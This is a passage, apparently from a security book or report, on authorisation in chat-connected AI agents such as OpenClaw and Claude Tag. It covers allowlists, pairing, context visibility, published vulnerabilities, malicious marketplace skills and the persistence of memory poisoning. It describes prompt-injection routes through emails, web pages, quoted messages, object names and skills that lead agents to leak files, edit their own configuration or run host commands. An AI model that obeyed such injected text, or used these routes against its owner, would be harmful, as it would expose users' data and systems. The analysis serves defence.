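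A runtime could still apply the idea outside the model. Anna might select her downloads folder in a window, and the runtime would then give the agent's tools access to that folder alone. If a stranger's email mentioned the salaries file, the tools could not open it. But the tools would still pick files inside the folder by name, so the old naming problem would remain there. Karp discusses this in *String processing errors* (2026), where Bob has a capability for a whole directory and uses a string to specify an object in it.

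A general assistant must also hold several capabilities at once, and it can use one for a purpose it wasn't meant to serve. Miller and colleagues warned that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion but does not guarantee it, because a program must keep track of what each capability is for. The programmer of Hardy's compiler could specify this once in code, but an agent's model has to infer it for every task from text that a stranger may have partly written.

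*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies capabilities to agents that delegate work to other agents. These capabilities keep data from going to destinations the user has not authorised. But the paper includes a proof that if outsiders can observe an authorised destination, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data sent there can prevent a leak. An agent that may read the price list and post to the public website therefore needs a further check on what it posts.

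(The word itself can mislead. Mellafe Zuvic's "capability gates" are menus of tools. In a reply to Karp (2025), in *Capabilities and prompt injection*, Miller complained that the "capabilities" in one defence against prompt injection, which are tags on pieces of data, "don't even sound vaguely like" the kind he works on.)

### If holding a reference is already permission

A designer of capability systems might object that being able to reach a program differs from being entitled to command it only in a badly designed system. Under the rules Frantz gives for capability systems, a program can get a capability only by starting out with it, receiving it from another program or creating the object it refers to. It can send messages only through capabilities it holds, so if it can reach another program, somebody has decided that it should. Matt Rice, another participant in the thread that Nicol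 started, says that possession implies authorisation. On this view, a separate check on each sender would be redundant.

This describes those systems well, but Anna's agent is not in one. A stranger can email her without first being granted a capability. An email address is the kind of name Hardy wanted to abolish, since anyone who learns it can use it.

Even in a pure capability system, the coincidence is more limited than it seems. A capability for the agent is permission to send it a message, but the effects depend on what the agent does next. Karp notes that a caller's authority changes when the program it calls changes its behaviour, even though the caller's permission stays the same. In the same thread, Rob Meijer gives the example of a borrowed car. Permission to use the car also lets the borrower drive it into a canal, which the lender never intended but cannot technically prevent.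 Miller listed "authority is about reachability" among the mistakes that even specialists make.

The objection is more useful as a design goal. If Anna gave Carla a separate agent with access only to the project schedule, anyone who could reach that agent would be entitled to everything it could do. OpenClaw treats everyone who can message an agent as sharing its tools' authority, instead of limiting the agent's access to what those people are entitled to.

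### "Inherently confusable"

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied Hardy's term to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research.

Programmers prevent SQL injection, the web-form attack on databases described earlier, with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before any outside text goes in. David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because the comparison suggests that a similar fix is coming. A parameterised query enforces a distinction that databases already make between commands and data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, nothing in the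 model marks that instruction as part of the CV rather than the recruiter's request.

He therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, he argues, but they can only make this one less likely to fail and less harmful when it does. They should assume that an attacker who gets text into the model can use its tools directly, and should rely on limits that ordinary software enforces, as in CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

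David C also passes on a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes text from some party keeps only that party's privileges. The rule resembles Biba's 1977 low-water mark policy, with permissions in place of integrity levels. It would have stopped EchoLeak, but it has the same drawback as Biba's policy. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

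*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites measurements showing that current models do not keep instructions and data usefully apart, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes them do so. This evidence is a stronger argument against the models than the fact that they predict tokens, because a system that only predicts tokens might still learn to ignore instructions in a CV nearly every time.

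*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation. The proof applies only to architectures that do not enforce a separation between the two, so it does not rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such a separation as an open research problem and lists candidates, including blocks of input that the model could read but not obey.

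*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to outright disagreement with the NCSC, although it does not answer the NCSC directly. It finds "real merit" in the comparison with SQL injection and expects that prompt injection will need a similar fix, a separation built into the architecture. The two positions differ mostly in how hopeful they are, and they are compatible because David C says only that there is a "good chance" that no equivalent fix will ever arrive.

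Hardy's case suggests a different criticism, that "inherently confusable" wrongly puts the fault in the deputy. Tymshare's compiler did exactly what its programmers had written, and a more sophisticated compiler could not have determined whose rights to use. David C says the second premise, that the agent acts on requests in its input, cannot be repaired. The other three concern permissions, the runtime and the routes by which text arrives, and an owner can change all of those without waiting for a better model.

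*Authorization Propagation* makes a related point about web applications, where authentication and access control remained hard even after parameterised queries had become universal. Similarly, a model that never mistook a stranger's email for an instruction would still have to deal with Ben, a permitted sender who openly asks the agent for something that only Anna may have.

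## Reaching an agent and being authorised to command it

Anna has put Ben on her list of permitted senders, so the gateway lets his messages through. That settles whether Ben may talk to the agent. It does not settle whether he may have the file he asks for, and by default OpenClaw has no later step that does. "Access to the agent" can mean either of these things, and several others. A person may be able to:

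- get text into the model's input by any route, direct or indirect (reachability)
- start a turn, so that the agent sets to work because of that person's message (admission)
- issue control commands such as `/restart`, which the runtime carries out itself
- cause a particular action, such as the deletion of a particular file
- change the configuration, including the lists that govern everything above

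Someone whose web page the agent opens can reach the agent but has no permission to do anything else. Ben can reach the agent and has been admitted, and what else he can do depends on settings that Anna may never have looked at.

### Who may start a turn

Every channel that carries direct messages has one of four policies, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. Under "pairing", the default, an unknown sender gets a code and must wait for the owner's approval. Under "allowlist", the gateway blocks unknown senders without offering a code. Under "disabled", it ignores all direct messages. Under "open", anyone may start a turn if the owner has also put an asterisk, meaning everyone, on the channel's allowlist. If the list still names particular people instead, only they get through, so choosing "open" by mistake does not by itself make the agent public.

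Pairing starts when Ben first writes to the agent. The gateway holds his message back and sends him an eight-character code without look-alikes such as 0 and O. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the code expires after an hour, and at most three requests can wait on each channel account. Anna can approve the request on OpenClaw's control page, where she sees Ben's sender ID, or at the command line, where she types the code. If Ben reads the code to her over the phone, she also knows that the account is his. OpenClaw doesn't require that step, so an owner in a hurry may approve an account because the name looks familiar.

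Approval normally gives Ben only direct-message access, but OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI* documents an exception. The command owner is the account that may run owner-only commands and approve dangerous actions. If an installation has no command owner yet, approving a code at the command line also gives the sender that role. This is convenient if Anna pairs her own account first, but if she pairs Ben's first, he becomes the command owner even if she only meant to let him message the agent. The control page avoids this problem by offering ownership as a separate checkbox.

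Ben's pairing does not authorise him in group chats, which have their own checks. OpenClaw works through Anna's own messaging accounts, so on WhatsApp it can see any group she belongs to. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the gateway first checks the group policy, which by default admits only listed groups and senders, and then the lists themselves. It then applies the mention gate, which makes the agent respond only to messages that mention it. A reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but it does not get an unlisted sender past the earlier checks. Any permitted member can pass the mention gate by typing the agent's name, so the gate does more to reduce noise than to prevent harm.

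OpenClaw used to advise owners to use open groups, where every member may start a turn, only as a last resort. It now calls them normal for a private room of trusted family, friends or colleagues, and recommends sender lists or mention gates where strangers can join or post. The newer advice is more realistic, but it gives part of Anna's decision about who may start a turn to whoever can add people to the room. Sender lists are also weak if they rely on names that users can change.

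### Text that gets in without starting a turn

If a group message fails only the mention gate, OpenClaw keeps it as context, and the text can be in the model's input the next time someone mentions the agent. Quoted replies, forwarded messages and the earlier part of a thread can enter the model's input in the same way.

OpenClaw therefore distinguishes trigger authorisation, its term for admission, from context visibility, which determines what other text the model sees once a turn has started. The allowlists control the former. A separate setting, `contextVisibility`, controls the latter, and OpenClaw gives it three values:

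| Value | What the model sees besides the message itself |
|---|---|
| `all` (default) | Quotes, history and forwarded text from anyone |
| `allowlist` | Only such text from permitted senders |
| `allowlist_quote` | The same, plus the one message that the sender explicitly quoted |

Suppose Carla is now a permitted sender in one of Anna's groups. She quotes a message from Dan, a supplier who is on none of Anna's lists, and asks the agent what he wants. By default, the model gets Dan's words along with Carla's. The strict setting removes Dan's words, so the agent can't answer Carla's question, which is presumably why the third value exists. None of the three values removes Dan's words if Carla copies them into her own message, because the filter works by sender.

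OpenClaw treats a report that the model can see text from unlisted people as a suggestion for hardening, not a security flaw, unless the reporter also shows that someone crossed a boundary, such as a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, because Dan has not started a turn. But it should not reassure Anna much, because an injection attack needs the outsider's text to be in the input, whoever started the turn.

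The setting also doesn't cover content the agent fetches with its tools. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends having a second agent without tools read web pages, emails and attachments and pass on a summary. This keeps any hostile text away from the shell, but the main agent still reads a summary that the text may have influenced.

### Commands, owner-only tools and settings

The runtime treats a message consisting of a slash and a command, such as `/restart`, as a control command. OpenClaw accepts control commands only from authorised senders, who by default include everyone with an approved pairing or a place on the channel's allowlist. An asterisk on the allowlist opens the ordinary commands to everybody. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes a separate list for commands, which replaces the other sources of authorisation once the owner fills it in.

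Only the command owner can use certain commands, including `/config`, which reads and changes settings, and `/export-session`. The list of command owners is separate from the lists of people who may chat, so an account can own an installation and still be unable to talk to the agent in a group whose list omits it. As a further precaution, `/config` and the command that runs shell commands directly are off until the owner enables them.

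Code can confuse these lists even when the documentation keeps them separate. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.21 that treated permission to message the agent as proof of ownership. It affected channels that accepted messages from everyone, enforced owner-only commands and had no explicit owner. In those channels, the software reused the asterisk from the chat list when it decided who the owner was, so anyone who could message the agent could pass the owner check for `/config`.

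OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes another authorisation flaw, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.24. A program connected to the gateway with permission to write messages could use a chat command to change the allowlists, which only an administrator should be able to do. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10.

OpenClaw also reserves certain tools for the owner. According to OSV, in February 2026 these were the tools for the gateway, scheduled jobs and WhatsApp login. The gateway tool now reads the configuration and starts updates, and OpenClaw keeps it owner-only because the configuration can expose secrets.

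An owner-only tool is a weaker safeguard than an owner-only command. Anna types a command herself, but the model chooses when to call a tool, and it may be reading a stranger's web page during Anna's turn. For example, OSV describes a flaw in the gateway tool, which at that time could write settings as well as read them. A list of forbidden settings protected the sensitive ones, but OpenClaw added new settings faster than anyone extended the list. A manipulated model with access to the tool could therefore make lasting changes to settings such as how commands ran or how the agent forwarded credentials.

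OpenClaw reversed the list so that the model could change only a few named settings, and later removed the tool's ability to change any settings. A separate tool now makes most lasting changes through a fixed set of operations. When a run has restricted permissions, a person must approve the change. Under the default, called Full Access, permitted changes go ahead without a prompt.

### Separate conversations on a shared account

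With OpenClaw's default settings, Anna's and Ben's direct messages go into the same session, so Ben could ask the agent what Anna wrote that morning. Anna can prevent this with the setting `dmScope: "per-channel-peer"`, which gives each sender a separate session on each channel. If Ben uses both Telegram and WhatsApp, she can link his accounts so that he has one session across both.

The session key only selects which history goes into the model's input, so it doesn't confine Ben to his own part of the system. His new conversation contains none of Anna's messages, but if he asks for her tax return, the command that opens it still runs under her account. OpenClaw calls the separation "a messaging-context boundary, not a host-admin boundary".

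By default, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. The OpenClaw project considers this consistent with its rule that everyone on a gateway trusts everyone else, but owners can restrict the access. Transcripts are also stored as files on the host, so an agent with a shell may be able to read them without the session tools.

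OpenClaw has one setting that bases a person's rights on who they are. In a group, the owner can switch tools on or off for individual senders. In OpenClaw's example, a Telegram group has no shell and no tools for reading or writing files, except that one user, identified by number, gets the shell back. This is closer to an access matrix than anything else in OpenClaw's chat settings, but the columns are whole tools, so a person who has the shell has it for every file. The setting also depends on who sent the current message, so when the privileged user starts a turn, the shell is available while the model reads what everyone else in the group has written.

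### Five people and one laptop

The tables compare five people. Anna is the owner and has registered her own account as command owner. Ben is a friend she has paired. Carla is on the allowlist of one group, Dan is the supplier whose message Carla quotes, and Erin wrote a web page that the agent opens. "Injection" means that something happens only if the model follows that person's words during someone else's turn.

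With default settings and a full set of tools, they can do the following:

| | Get text to the model | Start a turn | Use control commands | Cause actions through the agent | Change the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna**, owner | yes | yes | all enabled ones | yes | yes |
| **Ben**, paired friend | yes | by direct message | ordinary ones | yes | indirectly |
| **Carla**, group member | yes | in her group, with a mention | ordinary ones | yes | indirectly |
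| **Dan**, quoted | if someone quotes him | no | no | by injection | by injection |
| **Erin**, web author | if the agent opens her page | no | no | by injection | by injection |

Ben and Carla cannot use `/config`, but they could change the agent's settings indirectly by asking the agent to edit them. OpenClaw keeps its settings in a file in Anna's home directory, and the agent's shell runs under an account that can write there. OpenClaw tells owners to treat anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator. By that standard, a friend whom Anna paired so that he could ask about her calendar is close to being an administrator of her agent. The model might well refuse to edit its own settings for him, but its refusal is not a permission check.

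The hardened table starts from the baseline in OpenClaw's security guide. That baseline gives each direct-message sender a separate conversation, denies the agent the shell, file tools and scheduled jobs, and leaves it with messaging tools. The table adds three options from the documentation: `contextVisibility` is set to `allowlist`, the command list contains only Anna, and the agent has no web tools.

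| | Get text to the model | Start a turn | Use control commands | Cause actions through the agent | Change the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna**, owner | yes | yes | all enabled ones | messages only | yes |
| **Ben**, paired friend | yes | by direct message | no | messages only | no |
| **Carla**, group member | yes | in her group, with a mention | no | messages only | no |
| **Dan**, quoted | if someone retypes his words | no | no | messages, by injection | no |
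| **Erin**, web author | if someone pastes her text | no | no | messages, by injection | no |

Hardening greatly limits Dan and Erin, whose words now reach the agent only if somebody else passes them on. It also stops Ben and Carla from reaching the configuration. But in each table, Anna, Ben and Carla have the same entry in the column for actions. The hardened settings protect the laptop by taking the shell away from everyone, including Anna, who can no longer ask the agent to tidy her downloads folder.

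As a compromise, she could have OpenClaw run group conversations in a sandbox while the main session keeps its access to the host. Carla's requests would then be restricted, while Anna's would still have access to the host. But Ben's requests would also have that access if his direct messages go to the main session, as they do by default.

OpenClaw summarises its advice on limiting damage as "identity first, scope next, model last", where scope means where the agent can act, on the grounds that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked" rather than clever exploits. This order makes sense for a personal assistant with one user, but when there are several users, identity determines only who can reach the agent, and scope is much the same for all of them.

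### Checking the sender or the room

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs in a terminal on the user's own computer. It can receive chat messages through channels, a feature in research preview that includes Telegram, Discord and iMessage. The user must enable each channel when starting a session. Anthropic requires approved channel plugins to keep a list of permitted senders and silently drop messages from anyone else. On Telegram and Discord, the first entry on the list comes from pairing, much as in OpenClaw. On iMessage, messages that users send to themselves are accepted automatically.

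Anthropic recommends that developers who build their own channels check the sender's identity rather than the room's. The two checks are equivalent in a direct chat, but in a group, checking the room would let any member put messages into the session on the user's computer. OpenClaw's open groups work this way, by the owner's choice. Anthropic's rule is safer for a tool with a single user, because under it, adding someone to a chat group doesn't change who can instruct the agent.

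People on the sender list can sometimes approve the agent's tool calls as well as message it. If a channel relays approval prompts to the chat, anyone who can reply there can approve the calls. OpenClaw gives this power only to the command owner.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, makes the opposite choice and sets access by channel. It is an agent for the workplace chat service Slack, and anyone in a channel can call it by typing @Claude. An administrator gives it its own accounts in other services, such as GitHub, and decides whether each set of permissions applies to the whole workspace or to single channels. As a result, according to Anthropic, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." The agent runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, not on an employee's laptop.

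Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) defends this design by arguing that no one person's permissions are the right ones when three engineers and a product manager direct the agent together, and that agents now continue scheduled work long after the person who asked for it has logged off. The design also keeps personal accounts out of shared rooms, so nobody can use the agent there to reach a colleague's private documents. In one-to-one messages, the agent usually uses the individual user's own account.

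Under this model, a channel member who isn't allowed to open a code repository can still ask Claude to read it, if the channel has that permission. The member has authority without permission, like the visitor to Karp's web server. Here the administrator intends this, at least in principle, but may not have thought of every current and future member. Anthropic warns that when a public channel has permissions, the channel's rules for joining become the effective access control. Permissions can also depend on a channel's name, in which case anyone who can rename the channel can change what the agent may do there.

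The security company Tenable sent Anthropic a report about this access model on 30 June, and Anthropic explained the design the same day. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) concludes that companies should review channel membership and the agent's permissions together, because Slack administrators' decisions now affect access control.

Claude Tag draws some distinctions between people. On one of Anthropic's business plans, a company can restrict the agent to employees with certain roles. If an excluded employee replies in a thread that a permitted colleague started, Anthropic passes the reply to Claude marked as coming from someone who may not use the agent. Claude can read the reply but does not act on it. By default, Claude does not answer in channels that include guests from outside the company. An administrator can allow it to answer there with reduced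 access, and guests can then make requests but cannot approve tool calls. A company cannot, however, name the people who may use Claude in a particular channel.

Administrators and the managers they appoint control the agent's credentials, but by default any channel member who belongs to the company's Claude organisation can edit the agent's standing instructions for that channel. Anthropic describes those instructions as guidance and tells companies not to rely on them to block actions.

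### Whether everyone should share the agent's rights

OpenClaw is stricter than Claude Tag about who may share an agent, because it allows only one trust boundary per gateway. People who distrust one another should use separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

There is a good technical argument for this. Since the agent's commands all run under one account, a finer division would have to come from the runtime, which would need to work out what a shell command will do before allowing it. The OpenClaw project admits that its command approval system cannot account for every way a program might load further code. If the project promised to keep Ben away from Anna's files while giving both of them a shell, some owners would rely on protection that the software can't provide. A separate operating-system account for Ben provides a boundary that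 does not depend on OpenClaw.

The rule fits less well with the partial trust that is ordinary between colleagues. Anna trusts Ben with her calendar but not with her tax return, and the rule gives her no way to express this within one shared agent. Separate gateways require two configurations and two sets of credentials, and a task that involves both people has to cross between the gateways. OpenClaw has moved towards shared use, and now lets owners assign named roles that limit which agents a person may use and whose sessions they may see. However, OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes the permissions of connected clients as a guardrail inside one trusted domain, and recommends separate gateways for stronger separation.

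Trusting a person is also different from trusting every text that person passes on. Ben may be honest and still forward a message containing hostile instructions. A gateway shared only by friends has fewer people who might attack it on purpose, but text written by Dan or Erin can still reach the agent.

Other designs would keep the agent shared and calculate its rights for each request. Kolhe (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* that an agent in a shared room should retrieve only what everyone there may see, which is the rule Anna's search bot needed. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells software for managing permissions. Anthropic plans an optional check for Claude Tag that would let the agent act only if both the channel's permissions and the requester's allow it.

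Let P(x) be the set of things that x may do, let a be the agent and u the person asking, and let M be everyone in the room. The three rules are then:

- Shared authority, as in OpenClaw and Claude Tag today: P(a)
- Anthropic's planned check: P(a) ∩ P(u)
- Kolhe's rule: the intersection of P(m) over every m in M

They give different answers in the room with the search bot, where Anna may read all three documents and Carla only the schedule. If the agent may read all three, it can use these in its answer:

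| Rule | Carla asks | Anna asks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared authority | all three | all three |
| Agent and requester | schedule | all three |
| Everyone in the room | schedule | schedule |

Anthropic's planned check stops Carla from getting the salaries by asking for them, but it would let her read them if Anna asked. Kolhe's rule prevents both, but it makes little sense for actions other than disclosure. If Anna tells the agent to delete one of her own files, Carla's lack of permission to delete it is no reason to refuse, even if she is in the room. A shared agent would need to check the audience's permissions before showing information and the requester's permissions before taking other actions.

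Neither calculation helps with Erin's web page, because Anna is the requester during that turn. Both also work only if the system can compare each request with a list of permissions. It can do this for "Read this repository", because GitHub already records which employees may do so, but it usually can't for a shell command. OpenClaw's rule is therefore sound for an agent with an unrestricted shell, but harder to justify for one whose tools each do a single, well-defined thing.

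## The attack surface of a chat-driven agent

The attack surface of a system is the set of points where an outsider can try to influence it. Anna's lists of permitted senders protect only the channels. An outsider may also influence her agent through the gateway's network interface, the skills she installs, the content the agent reads, the notes it keeps, its scheduled jobs, or other agents that send it messages.

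A system with many entry points can still be safe if each one is well protected. Security advisories, the notices in which a project describes a flaw and its fix, give some idea of where OpenClaw's protections have failed.

### 470 reported flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw, and mapped each part to the stages of an attack at which attackers could exploit it. For selected flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix to find the mistaken assumption behind each one.

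| Part of the system | February snapshot | Full collection | Share of full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider, other agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
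| **Total** | **190** | **470** | **100%** |

The context window is everything in the model's input. The command policy decides which shell commands may run, tool dispatch carries out the model's tool calls, and the container is OpenClaw's sandbox. An outsider usually reaches these last three only after getting in some other way, but together they account for 185 of the advisories. The gateway has the most advisories and also the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

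The advisory counts depend heavily on who was looking for vulnerabilities and where they looked. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, and 247 came after that. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, reports that his company's AI system found 15 of the first 73, about a fifth, in a couple of weeks. The command policy had the most advisories in February but ranked third by April, even though its count had grown by 31. A change in what researchers were examining could explain that drop in rank as well as a change in the code could.

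The small figure for the context window can mislead because OpenClaw closes reports that show only prompt injection, so most successful injections would never become advisories. An owner who ranked risks by this table would put prompt injection near the bottom, even though the NCSC thinks it may never have a complete fix.

### Channels and changeable names

Anyone who messages an agent controls the text and, on many services, part of the identity attached to it. A chat service typically gives each account a permanent identifier, often a number, and lets the user choose a display name or handle. An allowlist of senders is reliable only if it uses the permanent identifier.

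Suwansathit and colleagues examined the 35 channel advisories in their February snapshot. In 13 of them, an adapter compared the allowlist with a name that users could change. On Nextcloud Talk, for instance, OpenClaw accepted a match with either the permanent ID or the display name. If Anna had put "ben" on her list, any user of the same server could have taken "ben" as a display name and received Ben's access. Telegram handles are unique, but if Ben gave up his handle, the next person to claim it would also get his place on Anna's list.

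OpenClaw deliberately let senders listed by Telegram username get through in groups. One of its automatic tests checked for this behavior, and the software passed. When the developers removed the feature, they kept the test but changed it to expect the sender to be blocked.

Simply removing it would have locked out everyone owners had listed by username, so the developers also wrote a tool that looks up each Telegram username and replaces it with the account's number. The tool finds whichever account holds the username when it runs, so if a username had already passed to someone else, the new holder's number would go on the list.

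The error appeared in about a dozen adapters because different developers wrote them without shared code for identifying a sender. Each service's documentation explained which identifier was permanent, but a readable name is easier for an owner to type. The researchers argue that one shared function, audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws. This seems right, although a mistake in that function would have opened every channel at once.

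Another 10 advisories concerned webhooks, the web requests a chat service sends the gateway when a new message arrives. A signature on the request shows that it came from the service. Several adapters accepted requests without checking the signature, in some cases through an exception that OpenClaw's documentation offered as a "less secure" option. An outsider could then pose as the chat service and supply any user's identifier, so even a permanent identifier gave no protection. The remaining 12 advisories involved adapters that leaked credentials, for example into log files, or passed hostile content to the agent.

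More channel flaws have appeared since the study. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists an authorisation bypass through WhatsApp group IDs that affected versions from 2026.3.22 until it was fixed in 2026.6.6. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) and *CVE-2026-100582* (2026), both entries from 26 September, describe missing authorisation in the Slack and Microsoft Teams adapters and are rated high severity.

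### The gateway's network interface

Someone who can connect to the gateway as if they were the owner's app can talk to the agent without being on any chat allowlist. They can also read the agent's configuration and, with enough permissions, change it.

By default, the gateway accepts only local connections, which keeps other computers out. But Anna's web browser runs on the same machine, and it runs code from every site she visits. Two separate flaws in early 2026 left the gateway open to attack through the browser.

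The first flaw is CVE-2026-25253. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the official US record, OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 took a gateway address from a link and connected to it without asking the user, sending a secret token that proves a program may connect to the gateway. An outsider who received the token could loosen the sandbox and tool settings and then run commands on the host. GitLab notes that restricting the gateway to local connections did not prevent the attack, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection.

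INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database entry, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The GCVE database includes a 3 February assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA recorded that a demonstration of the attack existed and that a successful attack would give total control, but that attackers could not automate it.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed the second flaw on 26 February. The gateway trusted connections from its own machine, so it did not limit their password attempts and approved new devices from there without asking. A website that the owner visited could exploit this through the browser. The researchers demonstrated a complete takeover in which the user saw nothing unusual. OpenClaw rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix in less than 24 hours.

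Oasis Security wrote that any website could take over an agent in this way, but the attack it described depended on guessing the gateway's password. The gateway can instead use a long random token, which an attacker could not realistically have guessed.

Oasis Security's post gives the flaw no nickname. It became known as ClawJacked in coverage such as Privacy Guides' *“ClawJacked” Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Take Control of OpenClaw* (2026). Some later papers attach the nickname to the wrong flaw. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, for example, use it for CVE-2026-25253. The two differ in almost every respect:

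| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 1 February 2026 | 26 February 2026 |
| Mistaken assumption | A gateway address in a link is safe | A connection from the same machine is safe |
| What the outsider got | The gateway's token | An administrator's session |
| Fixed in version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |

An owner who installed version 2026.1.29 thinking the two flaws were the same would have remained exposed to ClawJacked. An advisory from WASOC, the Western Australian government's security centre, may have encouraged that mistake. *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes websites hijacking an agent without user interaction, which fits ClawJacked, but lists only versions before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable. WASOC had received no reports of exploitation on the state government's networks.

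Smaller gateway flaws can also combine into a serious one. Suwansathit and colleagues described a chain in which one flaw could expose the gateway's token and another let anyone with the token rewrite the list of approved commands. Together, they made it possible to go from a single tool call to running commands on the host, although none of the advisories was rated critical. Each part of the software trusted the part before it, and no single check covered the whole path. OpenClaw has fixed these flaws.

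Some owners make their gateways reachable from the internet. Outsiders may still need a password or token to get in. However, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites Krebs on Security's finding that hundreds of exposed administrative interfaces were leaking complete configuration files, including the keys to other services.

### Installed skills

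Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. The author controls the skill's instructions, which the runtime loads into the model's input at the start of a session, and any programs bundled with them. When Suwansathit and colleagues examined the code, OpenClaw did not check whether a skill had been altered, and nothing in the model's input separated the skill author's instructions from the owner's.

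The researchers examined one malicious skill that posed as a tool for financial data but had no such function. Its instructions listed an additional program as a requirement, and the agent would advise the user to install that program, which was malware. OpenClaw's command policy could not have blocked it, because the user, in effect acting as the deputy, installed it by hand and the agent ran no command.

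Criminals have used this route on a large scale. Li and colleagues report that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12%, and that the total later reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. ClawHub was also growing, so the share of malicious skills may not have risen. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

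All such counts depend on how the investigators define malicious. Zheng and colleagues summarise a study that ran three scanners on 67,453 skill submissions. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner and just 0.69% by all three. One scanner looks mainly for bundled malware, while another checks whether the instructions themselves seem risky. The disagreement could mean many false alarms, many missed attacks or both. Zheng and colleagues also describe a separate benchmark in which simpler scanning methods missed up to 89% of malicious skills whose danger lay in their wording or in how their parts worked together.

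A skill can also be dangerous without being malicious, because it may do what its author promised and still have a vulnerability that an outsider could exploit. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills contained at least one vulnerability.

An agent can also be compromised through the software it depends on. Early in 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. According to Zheng and colleagues, this affected OpenClaw installations and could install remote-control malware on Windows, Linux and macOS. The attack did not rely on a language model, and careful selection of skills would not have prevented it.

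Only 6% of the advisories in the Texas A&M study concern skills, but skills provide the clearest evidence of criminal use. Advisories describe flaws in OpenClaw's code, and a malicious skill mostly uses the software as its developers designed it, so the number of advisories is a poor guide to how often criminals use a particular route.

### Content the agent reads

Anyone whose email, document or search result the agent reads is in the same position as Erin, whose web page the agent opened. Such an outsider does not need to be on a list, and may not even know that Anna has an agent.

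People can also get text into the agent's input by naming things. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four advisories in which the text came from Slack channel details, error log headers, linked resource names, and folder names. Developers had treated all four as plain information and had not considered that someone might write a name as an instruction.

The researchers model attacks of this kind in six stages. Five come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers added the other, context manipulation, which comes after the outsider gets text to the agent and before the agent acts on it. No hostile code has to run during this stage, and the command policy later receives what looks like an ordinary tool call.

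Whether the agent acts on hostile text depends partly on the model, but the runtime also affects how far an attack can go. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents of the OpenClaw family on 205 cases. It compared OpenClaw with KimiClaw, a hosted variant from the company Moonshot AI, with both running the same model, Kimi K2.5. Attacks that tried to spread from one computer to others succeeded 8.3% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.7% on KimiClaw. These percentages would fit one success in twelve attempts on OpenClaw and eight in twelve on KimiClaw, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The paper attributes it to KimiClaw's deeper integration of tools and more permissive runtime.

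### Memory files and scheduled tasks

A hostile web page normally affects only the turn in which the agent reads it. The effect can last much longer if the agent saves some of the page's text to memory, because the agent can write to some of the background files that the runtime loads into its input. A sentence the agent reads on a web page on Monday may return on Friday as one of its own notes. By then the page may be gone, and Anna may have no reason to connect the agent's behaviour with anything it read.

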